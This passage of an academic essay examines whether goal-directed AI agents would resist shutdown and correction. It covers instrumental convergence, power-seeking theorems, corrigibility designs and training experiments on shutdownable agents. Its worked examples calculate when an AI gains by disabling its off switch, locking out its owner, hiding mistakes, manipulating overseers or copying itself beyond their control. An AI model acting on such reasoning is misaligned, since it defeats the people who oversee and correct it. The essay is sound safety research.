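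Their distress shows that obedience is poor evidence of contentment. Milgram also found that obedience depended heavily on the situation. When two of his assistants, posing as volunteers, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went on to the highest shock. The experimenter gave the same orders, but participants now had company in defying him, as the females at Yerkes did when they barked at Jimoh.

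Something other than orders may have kept Milgram's volunteers going. His experimenter urged them on with four set phrases. The last, that they had no choice, was the most like a command. In a partial repetition of the study, Burger and colleagues (2011) found that nobody continued after hearing it. But the experimenter used it only on people who had already objected several times, so Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) gave different people different phrases in a milder task. Appeals to the value of the research worked better than commands. People can therefore do terrible things under direction and still object to a direct order.

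People who gladly give up decisions are a harder problem for the idea that everyone dislikes being controlled. More than a quarter of the participants in the lottery experiment would pay a stranger to choose for them. Grüner and Rohde, in *The Value of Choice*, let a large German sample take a preselected lottery or choose between two others. Participants leaned towards the preselected lottery, and on average they would have paid to avoid the extra choice. Choosing takes effort and exposes people to regret. Delegating can also shift the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found that people who handed an unfair decision to someone else largely escaped punishment for the result.

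Most of these people kept some control, because they decided whether to delegate and could choose differently next time. A passenger who is happy to let a taxi driver choose the route may still object if the driver locks the doors. So people can be willing to delegate and still strongly dislike coercion. But their willingness to delegate shows that many people place no value on making a particular choice themselves, and some would rather not make it.

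### How a means becomes an end

If people dislike being controlled even when nothing else is at stake, they can't just be calculating afresh each time what they would lose. The convergent account could still explain why the aversion exists, because selection can make an animal want a useful thing for its own sake.

Animals need food for energy, and those that ate enough left more offspring. But an animal can't trace the effect of each meal on its future offspring, so selection gave it a desire to eat and a liking for tastes that usually come with energy. Sheffield and Roby (1950) found that hungry rats learned to run to water sweetened with saccharin, which gave them no nourishment. The rats wanted sweetness for its own sake, although their liking for it evolved because sweet foods had nourished their ancestors.

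Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) give a general reason why evolution should work this way. If an animal understood perfectly how its actions affect its reproduction, it would need no goal except reproduction. Real animals don't understand this well, so they do better if they also value some of the steps that lead to it.

The same reasoning applies to control. Suppose an animal faces ten attempts to control it, eight of them harmful. It loses 5 each time it gives in to a harmful attempt, nothing when it gives in to a harmless one, and 1 each time it resists. An animal that always gives in loses 40. One that always resists loses 10, including 2 from resisting the harmless attempts. A third animal assesses each attempt and resists only the harmful ones, so it loses 8 plus whatever the assessments take. If each assessment takes 0.5, it loses 13 in total and does worse than the animal that always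 resists. If each takes 0.1, it loses 9 and does better.

A blanket dislike of control can therefore be the best trait for selection to produce in an animal that finds it slow or risky to judge each case. Such a dislike would also produce the modest preference seen in the experiments, which persists when money no longer depends on it. In this example, convergence has a role in the origin of the trait, since the dislike spreads only if control is harmful fairly often. But an agent would have the dislike itself only if some process had shaped it in this way. An agent that could easily work out whether a given form of control would harm it would gain little from the dislike, and might accept harmless control without protest.

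None of this proves that the human aversion arose by selection. People can also come to value a means for its own sake during their own lives, as the psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937. His example was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it after he has grown rich. In the same way, a child who learns that adults usually spoil a game when they take over could come to dislike being directed. If so, an agent that did not evolve might also acquire the dislike, provided its training rewarded resistance often enough.

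## Does having a goal give an agent a reason to resist control?

An agent can have a reason to resist control without disliking it. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave the example of a robot built to play chess. Nobody has given the robot a fear of death, but it can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so any plan that lets this happen is bad when judged by chess alone. The robot would also gain by copying itself onto other machines and taking resources that could improve its play. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected them in advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

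This reasoning also applies to agents without primate ancestors. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says it applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including bacteria, companies and committees. He was replying to critics who thought it applied only to systems that had evolved. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues from the usefulness of power for many objectives, so its case doesn't rely on humans as evidence. This is his answer to the similar objection that humans seek power only because of their particular evolutionary history. He takes more seriously the possibility that engineers could easily train the tendency away because, unlike evolution, they would be trying to.

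### The steps of the argument

We can combine Omohundro's version of the argument with Bostrom's in six steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that it has not yet achieved.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running and keeps the goal.
3. Somebody may switch it off or change its goal before then.
4. The agent therefore has some reason to prevent this.
5. If nothing else it cares about outweighs that reason, its best plan includes resisting.
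6. An agent that is good at finding and carrying out its best plan will resist.

An agent may have some reason to resist control, have an overriding reason to resist, or actually resist, and these are easy to confuse. A man who hates needles has some reason to skip his vaccination, but he goes if he cares more about his health. Someone in a burning building has an overriding reason to leave, but he'll stay in bed if he doesn't know about the fire.

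Running for longer doesn't help with every goal. A robot whose only task is to post a letter gains nothing by staying on once the letter is in the box, and if a robot's goal is to switch itself off, a person who switches it off is helping it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a paper on people's power to override AI systems, therefore limits the argument to goals that need the agent itself to go on working. This excludes jobs that the agent can delegate, or that finish by themselves once started.

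What the controller does also matters. Suppose the owner of a coffee robot stops it in the corridor to tell it that the coffee machine has moved. The interruption makes the coffee more likely to arrive. The argument gives an agent a reason to resist only control that it expects to set back its goal. Clark calls an agent settled if it does not expect its overseers' corrections to help. Even a robot that is certain of its goal may not be settled, because it may expect its owner to catch mistakes that it would otherwise make.

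This is one place where the argument does not match human behaviour. In the lottery experiment, people paid to choose between two prospects they liked equally, whereas an agent that cared only about its winnings would pay nothing.

Changing an agent's final goal usually makes that goal less likely to be achieved, but there are exceptions. An agent in a conflict might gain by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, if its rivals can see the change and leave it alone as a result. Bostrom adds that an agent might simplify its goals if part of them took up a lot of memory and would probably never matter. In both cases the agent chooses the change because it serves the goals it already has, so neither case makes it more willing to let somebody else rewrite them.

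Omohundro expected capable AI systems to become good planners whatever their design. To explain why, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could travel in circles for ever, spending money without ending up better off. He argued that a system that could rewrite itself would remove flaws like this and end up maximising expected utility. That means weighting the value of each possible result by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total.

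Bostrom was more cautious. He argued that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them, and that removing them takes effort. So we can't assume that every capable system will become an ideal planner. But even an imperfect planner can resist shutdown. A robot fetching coffee only has to predict that the coffee won't arrive if it stops halfway.

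### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose that Russell's coffee robot, from the 2019 exchange with LeCun and Zador, values only delivering the coffee, which is worth 1 to it, and that there is a 0.1 chance of somebody switching it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9. If it disables the switch, it can expect 1, minus any value lost in disabling it and minus the chance that people retaliate and stop the delivery. The robot therefore gains by disabling the switch only if the loss and the risk add up to less than 0.1.

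In Russell's model, preventing shutdown carries no penalty and no risk, so the robot should try to prevent it however small the chance of shutdown. Zador objected that people may retaliate, and the table uses invented numbers to compare four plans in that case.

| Plan | Cost | Chance of shutdown | Chance that retaliation stops the delivery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
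| Attack the person | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Lock the door behind it | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Hurry | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.94 |

With these numbers, Zador is right that attacking the person is a bad plan, but locking the door is still worth it, and is a simple version of the forcefield he suggested. His objection rules out methods that provoke people, and if every method would lose the robot more than 0.1, it should do nothing. It would still stand to lose 0.1, though, so it would have a reason to resist as soon as it found a method that lost it less or drew less attention. It might also resist in ways that nobody would notice, such as hurrying.

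The robot's other goals can also change the answer. Suppose it values its owner's ability to stop it, and this lowers the value of locking her out by 0.2, to 0.77. The robot should then hurry instead. This is what Thorstad and Rossi had in mind when they pointed out that agents can care about several things. The robot still has a reason to lock the door, though, and the second goal may not always outweigh it. If the chance of shutdown rose to 0.6 and hurrying still halved it, hurrying would be worth only 0.69, and the robot should lock the door.

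### One way to be off, many ways to be on

Russell chose the robot's goal, so his example can't show how many other goals would lead to the same behaviour. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied reward functions, the rules that give each state of a model a score. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

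Suppose a robot can end up switched off or in one of four rooms, and will stay permanently wherever it ends up. There are 120 ways to assign any five different scores to these five outcomes. In 24 of them, being off gets the top score. In the other 96, or 80%, the robot does best to stay on.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as, roughly, the value it could achieve from its present position, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose a robot can either be off or stay on and choose one of four rooms, and each of these five outcomes is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. Being off and each individual room score 0.5 on average, but the best of the four rooms scores 0.8 on average. The robot therefore has more power when it is on.

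The theorem is about agents that behave optimally, and real agents may not. It also describes most reward functions, so it doesn't show what any particular one favours. Clark notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained AI systems do not optimise reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting method. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has six states and the robot still has its four rooms, the best of the ten outcomes is in Dreamland for 60% of the ways to assign the scores, so most reward functions would send the robot there permanently.

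If so, perhaps we could make AI systems safe just by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad has more sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see the six states as much the same and value them alike. But then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and that includes the original count of one off state against four rooms.

This is a strong objection to treating the 80% as a probability. The figure depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes, and nobody chooses an AI system's goals by shuffling scores. Thorstad gives the example of a man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. We could swap the values he gives those two outcomes on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. He also isn't more dangerous just because there are many ways to hurt her.

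*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea of power as a convergent instrumental goal is partly right but often of little use for prediction. The paper proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, if a robot can control either a kitchen or a garage, neither option may count as more power. The idea is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Staying on and shutting down may also be easier to rank, because an agent that is off can do nothing.

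### Random desires and unfinished jobs

Several philosophers have questioned the convergence argument, including Gallow and, according to Thorstad, Sharadin (2025). In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow investigated what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and, as Clark reports, towards choices that give it more options later. But he found no bias towards survival, and concluded that we should give no better than even odds that the agent will promote its own survival.

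Gallow's result counts against the claim that nearly all agents would resist being shut down, but it matters less for other kinds of control. Retraining threatens an agent's desires, and strict supervision may leave it with fewer choices, so even an agent with random desires would be slightly biased towards resisting both. A particular agent's desires could easily override these biases.

Clark replies that we don't need to select desires at random to find a reason to resist. If any goal requires an agent to keep working for some time, the agent will achieve less of it if somebody stops it too early. If X is what the agent would achieve without interference, v is the chance that people intervene, and L is what it loses on average when they do, it can expect to achieve X − vL, which falls as v rises. The reason to resist comes from the job being unfinished, so the argument doesn't depend on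 how common such goals are among all possible ones.

This reply works, but it establishes only that an agent with an unfinished goal has some reason to resist. Clark admits that this claim is "nearly analytic", or true almost by definition once he has stated its conditions. Still, the reply moves the discussion away from imaginary populations of random minds. People give AI systems jobs that they want done, so most of these systems will have unfinished work whenever someone might switch them off. The reply doesn't address how much the systems care about that work compared with everything else they have learned to care about.

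A benevolent goal doesn't remove the reason to resist control either. Clark considers an agent whose goal is human welfare. It can't serve that goal by killing everyone, but it might expect to do more good if the people who can override it were less inclined to. He estimates that there are about 20,000 of these people, counting the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the agent simply adds up everyone's welfare, manipulating those 20,000 reduces the total by at most about 0.00025%, and almost any gain for everybody else would outweigh that loss.

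The agent's calculation changes if it regards manipulation as forbidden, or if it counts people's control over their own future as part of their welfare. In the second case, manipulating the overseers harms everyone, including people the agent never contacts. The agent would also have more to lose if it had to mislead the wider public to reduce the chance of intervention.

### Who would leave the button alone?

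In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which agents would leave a shutdown button alone. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a situation in which an agent can try to prevent a press, try to press the button itself, or do neither. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.1 if it does neither, 0.02 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to press the button. An agent that prefers to stay on has a 0.98 chance of doing so if it interferes, compared with 0.90 if it leaves the button alone. An agent that prefers to be off has a 0.9 chance of being shut down if it tries to press the button, compared with 0.1 if it doesn't interfere. Only an agent with no preference between being on and being off has nothing to gain from either action.

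Thornley's proof doesn't require the agent to put numbers on what it wants. It rests on these assumptions:

- Adding other options to the menu doesn't change the agent's preferences.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- It likes a higher chance of something it prefers.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between two results that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later and working backwards.
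- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law of interrupting AI systems, summarises Thornley's three theorems as showing that such agents often try to influence the shutdown button even when they must give up something they value to do so. According to Clark, the more patient they are, the more they will give up. For example, a robot that delivers one coffee a day might value each day's delivery half as much as the previous day's. All its deliveries from tomorrow onwards would then be worth as much as one delivery today, so a 0.1 chance of permanent shutdown tonight would mean an expected loss of 0.1 of a delivery. If it valued each delivery at 99% of the one before, its future deliveries would be worth 99 deliveries today, and the same risk would mean an expected loss of 9.9.

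LeCun replies that a coffee robot can be turned off once the coffee arrives. That is a good reply for a robot with a single errand, but a much weaker one for a patient agent whose job never ends.

Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem shows much about what agents would do if asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to stay on but also prefer to shut down if people ask. Such an agent cares whether it has tampered with the button after a request, so it doesn't meet the last of Thornley's assumptions. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that the system may be about to cause harm it hasn't foreseen.

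Whether a request makes an agent more willing to stop depends on what else it cares about. Suppose a coffee robot's owner announces that she is about to switch it off, raising the chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 0.9. If the robot cares only about coffee, it should now be willing to give up as much as 0.9 of the coffee's value to stop her, nine times as much as before. The announcement gives the robot a reason to stop if it cares about her wishes or her safety.

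Thorstad accepts that his opponents could assume AI systems will be largely unconcerned with what people want, but he says they would have to argue for this. That is fair, but his own evidence is limited too, because people have bred and trained dogs to obey. His dog is evidence that a goal-directed animal can give way on request, but not that agents will do so without similar treatment.

### Goals that fit the training

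Developers shape an AI system's goals by training it, so the goals are far from random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) investigated whether trained agents still have an incentive to avoid shutdown. They assumed that an agent learns a goal during training, meaning that it comes to favour some outcomes over others.

Training rules out goals that would have earned a low reward, but several goals may fit the training equally well. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The goals of collecting keys and opening chests had led to much the same behaviour in training.

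Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit an agent's training the training-compatible goal set. They imagine a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or go on to states that it never met in training. They take any compatible goal for which shutting down is best and swap the value of being off with the value of a new state that the agent could keep returning to. The altered goal fits the training just as well, because neither state came up in training. But a patient enough agent with the altered goal would stay on.

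If there are three such states, each goal that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on. If all the compatible goals are equally likely, the agent will avoid shutdown about three times in four, and more often if there are more such states.

Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible because it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. A system that had learned not to steal garden snakes might then be as likely as not to steal an albino one. Current AI systems do far better, because they learn about general features of situations, such as whether something is theft. He thinks they could also learn in general that they should honour requests to shut down.

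Thorstad's objection defeats the inference from the number of compatible goals to the agent's probable behaviour, but it doesn't establish that a system will learn the general lesson that people want. If developers reward a system only for finished jobs, it might learn the equally general lesson that anything that stops a job is an obstacle. Thorstad sees the point of worrying that current training includes little experience of shutdown requests, and he sees the point of proposals to add more. He denies only that the theorem supports the worry.

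### What resistance costs

Whether an agent's reason to resist control is overriding depends on how much it would lose by resisting. Clark compares four ways in which an agent could respond to people who can override it. It could put up with the risk, make itself indispensable, influence their decisions, or take away their power. In a slightly simplified version of his formula, an attempt to reduce the risk is worth qG − c − pH more than putting up with it. Here q is the chance of success, G is the loss that success would prevent, c is what the agent gives up by trying, p is the chance of provoking people to intervene, and H is how much worse off the agent would be if they did.

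Suppose the coffee robot could try to overpower its owner to remove the 0.1 risk of being shut down. The attempt has a 0.7 chance of success and uses up 0.01 of value either way. Failure leads to certain shutdown, which leaves the robot 0.9 worse off than before. The attempt is worth (0.7 × 0.1) − 0.01 − (0.3 × 0.9) = −0.21, so the robot should accept the risk. Overpowering her would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 0.91. Like the weak animal facing a stronger rival, the robot has a good reason to resist but would lose too much if it failed.

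It might still gain by hiding its mistakes from her. Suppose hiding them has a 0.5 chance of halving the risk, uses up 0.005 of value, and carries a 0.01 chance that she finds out and switches it off. The net gain is then small, at 0.025 − 0.005 − 0.009 = 0.011.

The robot would also lose whatever its owner does for it. If she charges its battery, and losing this would leave it worse off by more than 0.1, overpowering her is worse than doing nothing, even if overpowering her takes no resources and is certain to succeed. Clark thinks this will protect people less as AI systems become more capable and need them less.

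Clark compares AI systems with employees and companies, which almost never overthrow the people with power over them. Instead they make themselves hard to replace, lobby, and keep information to themselves. If AI systems face similar trade-offs between open defiance and quiet influence, we should expect quiet influence more often, and a lack of defiance would be weak evidence that they have no reason to resist. But Clark acknowledges that nobody can yet measure these trade-offs for a real system, so we can't use his comparison to predict which response a system would choose.

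### From staying on to taking over

Arguments for catastrophe must show much more than that an agent will avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that even if many agents are likely to seek power, it doesn't follow that they would seek enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

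Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but did not prove it. Thorstad notes that an agent has power in their sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

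Bostrom limits his account in ways that people often leave out. He thinks an extremely wide range of goals would lead a superintelligent machine without rivals to gather resources indefinitely, because advanced technology would make this easy. But he adds that agents that lack such technology or face others of similar power may not find it worth the effort.

An agent can also protect itself without ruling anyone. Clark uses the term "bypass" for an AI system copying itself to computers that its overseers don't control, much as a forager might move to another camp to get away from a bully. This would be serious resistance to control, but not domination. But if people kept finding and deleting the copies, a system trying to keep running might be able to do so only by controlling those people.

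### Noticing the reason and acting on it

An agent with an overriding reason to resist control can act on that reason only if it recognises it. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise what would serve their goals, but intelligence in a narrow field doesn't guarantee this. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and none has ever tried to stop anyone from unplugging it. They search only through moves on a board, whereas Omohundro's robot can also predict what will happen to the computer it runs on and do something about it.

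Even when an agent does notice, we may not be able to predict how it will act. Bostrom thinks we can expect a superintelligent agent to pursue convergent instrumental goals but can't foresee exactly how, because it may think of methods we haven't. A designer who guards the off switch may therefore miss some other way the agent resists control.

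## Which goal-directed agents would accept control?

A designer could try to build an agent with no reason to resist control, instead of guarding against every way it might resist. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, alteration and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015. As Thorstad summarises their definition, a corrigible agent also doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and remains correctable as it develops. An agent that did all this and still pursued a goal well would be a counterexample to the convergent account. Researchers have proposed several candidates, but each lacks something that makes ordinary goal-directed agents useful.

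### Goals that run out

As LeCun pointed out, Russell's coffee robot has no reason to resist being switched off once the coffee has arrived. Designers could use this by giving an agent a goal with a deadline. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2022 proposal of this kind, in which the agent prefers to shut down after a set period.

A deadline reduces an agent's incentive to resist control more than a limit on quantity does. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips may keep checking its count forever. If it cares only about how many paperclips exist at six o'clock, it gains nothing by checking at seven. It still has a reason to resist before six, but it has less at stake than an agent whose job never ends.

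Suppose a project takes 100 days, each day's work is worth 1, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will permanently stop the agent on the first morning. An agent that cares about the whole project expects to lose 10 and would give up almost that much to remove the risk, while an agent that cares only about the current day's work expects to lose 0.1.

A hundred one-day agents could do much of the same work, just as a bricklayer can help build a cathedral without caring whether anyone finishes it. But somebody has to choose the tasks and make sure the results fit together. If a person does this, the project can go only as fast as she can check the work. If another agent does it, that agent's goal lasts as long as the project, so it has a reason to resist control for that whole time.

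The quality of some work also becomes clear only much later. An agent designing a bridge could have the goal of getting an engineer's approval by Friday. That goal doesn't require the bridge to stand, so the agent might hide a weakness she was unlikely to notice. Short-term goals make an agent easier to stop, but they leave people to judge whether its work is any good.

A more extreme design makes shutdown the agent's goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it will switch itself off as soon as it can. Its designers could withhold shutdown until it had done some work. The agent would then have a reason to work, but also a reason to frighten them into switching it off early.

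### An assistant that isn't sure what you want

Russell, who devised the coffee robot, also co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which presents one of the best-known designs for an agent that leaves its switch alone. The paper describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

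Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If she never makes a mistake, she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot should leave its switch alone, because she would press it only to prevent something the robot also wants to prevent.

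But people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly 20% of the time, she allows only 80% of the good plans and lets through 20% of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 5. If she errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 3, so the robot should act without asking. Waiting and acting are worth the same when she errs 30% of the time, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. When a good plan would help as much as a bad one would hurt, as here, the robot should defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does.

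Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Similarly, a robot has no reason to welcome a shutdown unrelated to its plan, such as one caused by a lightning strike. If lightning would stop the robot half the time, waiting would be worth 2.

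A robot built this way may also become less willing to defer as it learns. Once it is 99% sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for a faultless person is worth 9.9. It should then stop deferring to anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with other ways to learn what people want might disable its switch first, then find out what they want and decide what to do. Readers of an online essay, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, raise a related problem called fully updated deference. After the robot has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer unless it still expects people to be right more often than it is.

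Designers could keep the robot uncertain for longer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants reduces the value it can produce, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. Some uncertainty is still necessary, because according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that deals with fallible people will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

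The philosopher Sven Neth doubts that even a robot that is unsure what people want would reliably defer to them. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer always matches what she really wants. Because asking gains so little, Rob should book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading.

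Alice's answer may mislead Rob, for example if he mishears her or if she lies or deceives herself. He might still want to hear it, because he can listen and then ignore it, whereas deferring means doing what she says. The original argument treated listening and deferring as nearly the same, but Neth shows that when answers can mislead, Rob may want to listen without wanting to defer.

Neth also questions whether every agent would want to learn. An agent that pays special attention to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it, and we might want AI systems to be cautious in this way. An agent may also doubt that it will respond correctly to what it learns. An AI system would have good reason for this doubt, because updating beliefs exactly by the rules of probability can take an impractical amount of computation.

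The robot may fail to defer even to someone who always chooses rationally. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code to delete a person's files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code was written for, and only the person knows which version she has. Running the code on the wrong version can crash her computer. The plan that serves her best can still involve acting without asking her.

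These objections show that a robot isn't guaranteed to defer, though it could still defer most of the time. Neth replies that one failure might do permanent damage, and that misleading answers are too common for us to assume such failures would be rare. He also points out that designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down exactly what people want. But if the robot's deference depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right, which may be just as hard.

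The uncertain robot is also a weaker counterexample to the convergent account than it first appears. It accepts control because it expects control to help with its goal, much as a coffee robot should welcome news that the coffee machine has moved. When the uncertain robot no longer expects control to help, it has the same reason to resist as any other agent.

### Preferences that change on request

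Thorstad's dog drops foul food when told to, although nothing suggests it has come to doubt its judgment about food. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing unconditional preferences from conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances, such as after somebody has made a request.

An AI system that wanted to keep working until someone asked it to stop would have two sets of preferences, and it might care which one applied. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, encountered this problem when they tried to describe an agent that would follow instructions until someone pressed a button and then shut down cleanly. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their account. If pressing the button simply swaps one goal for the other, an agent that can edit its own code will delete the swap, because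 changing goals would interfere with the first one. The researchers therefore considered an agent with a single goal that scores results one way before someone presses the button and another way afterwards.

Suppose that continuing its work is worth 8 to this agent, and that shutting down after a button press is worth 5. It will shut down once somebody presses the button, but until then it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the designer raised the value of shutting down to 8, the agent would gain nothing by preventing or causing a press. But if its work then went badly and continuing was worth only 6, it would gain 2 by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. The designer would have to keep adjusting the value of shutting down as the agent's prospects changed.

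A dog can have the same incentives. A dog that gets a treat whenever it drops something may pick up rubbish so that its owner will tell it to drop it. If it gets nothing, it may learn to swallow things before its owner notices.

Thorstad answers that an agent that respects people's wishes would also object to preventing a shutdown request. His version of the shutdown problem requires this as well as obedience. It allows the agent to encourage a request, since we would want an agent that was about to cause a disaster to raise the alarm. But the objection to preventing requests is an additional preference, and it has to cover every way of avoiding a request, including keeping the overseer from learning anything that would lead her to make one. It must also be stronger than the agent's preference for finishing its work.

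Conditional preferences can make an agent obey an order that has already reached it, but they don't by themselves stop it from trying to influence which orders it gets. Dogs seem fairly good at both obeying orders and not trying to influence which orders they get. However, breeders have selected dogs over many generations, as they did with tame foxes, and a dog has few ways to influence its owner.

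### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes removing the preference that makes shutdown worth resisting. His agent has preferences between two runs of the same length, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. If it will be on for an hour, it would rather collect four coins than three. It picks at random between two coins in an hour and four coins in two hours.

Thornley's agent has no preference between shorter and longer runs, but it isn't indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose tea if someone adds a penny to the offer. Thornley's agent picks at random between two coins in an hour and three coins in two hours, and it still picks at random if the longer run offers four coins, though it prefers four coins to three when the runs are the same length. The theorems that Thornley (2024) proved in *The Shutdown Problem* don't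 apply to this agent, because they assume that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

Thornley argues that, under some further assumptions, such an agent will never give anything up to change its chances of being shut down. Cullen and colleagues compare it to a person who is certain that nothing he does can affect when he dies. He may work hard in the time he has, but he has no reason to spend any of it trying to live longer.

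Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in grids of up to 5×5 squares, which contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. An agent went through the same grid 32 times and earned less for a coin if it kept choosing the same run length. When two lengths were available, repeating the first choice on the second attempt cut the reward by about 5%, while switching raised it by about 5%. The agent couldn't remember its earlier choices, so it couldn't alternate between lengths, and its best policy was to choose at random.

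On grids they had never seen, ordinarily trained agents consistently chose one run length. The specially trained agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 means choosing each length equally often. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the specially trained agents collected about 74% of the coin value available in the time they had chosen, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this advantage, and suggest that acting partly at random kept the agents from learning the training grids too exactly.

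They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between shorter and longer jobs. Qwen chose the longer job 99.5% of the time before training and 48.7% afterwards. In a harder test, the models could do their task less well in exchange for a later shutdown, a choice that never appeared in training. In one example, a model is drafting a mayor's speech and can spend time making an early shutdown less likely, which would make the speech worse.

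| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Make early shutdown less likely | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximized its average score would interfere, but one that had learned Thornley's pattern would not, because interfering lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late. After training, Qwen's average probability of interfering fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which interfering was the most likely answer fell from more than half to under 1% for both models.

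This is a good result for a test that differed from the training, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions and had no real work to lose. Llama also generalized too broadly and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when a delay improved the work at every run length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could gain time by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did this from 91% to 47%.

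Thorstad objects that these agents perform worse. In a grid with a coin worth 2 within reach and a coin worth 4 that takes longer to reach, an ordinary agent presses the delay button and gets 4, while the random chooser gets 3 on average. If the far coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the random chooser averages 51. The gap grows without limit as the far coin's value rises. Thorstad compares such an agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

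Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent only with what it could have done in the time it chose. In many jobs, though, people decide how long the agent runs, so the agent would not be choosing that time at random. Thornley argues that his agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

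Some of the loss will probably remain, because it comes from the same property that makes the agent safe. An agent that won't go out of its way to avoid shutdown also won't go out of its way to recharge its battery, if it counts a flat battery as a shutdown. Designers would also have to treat retraining as the end of a run. Otherwise the agent could be neutral about being switched off and still protect its goals from change.

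### Wanting only to be correctable

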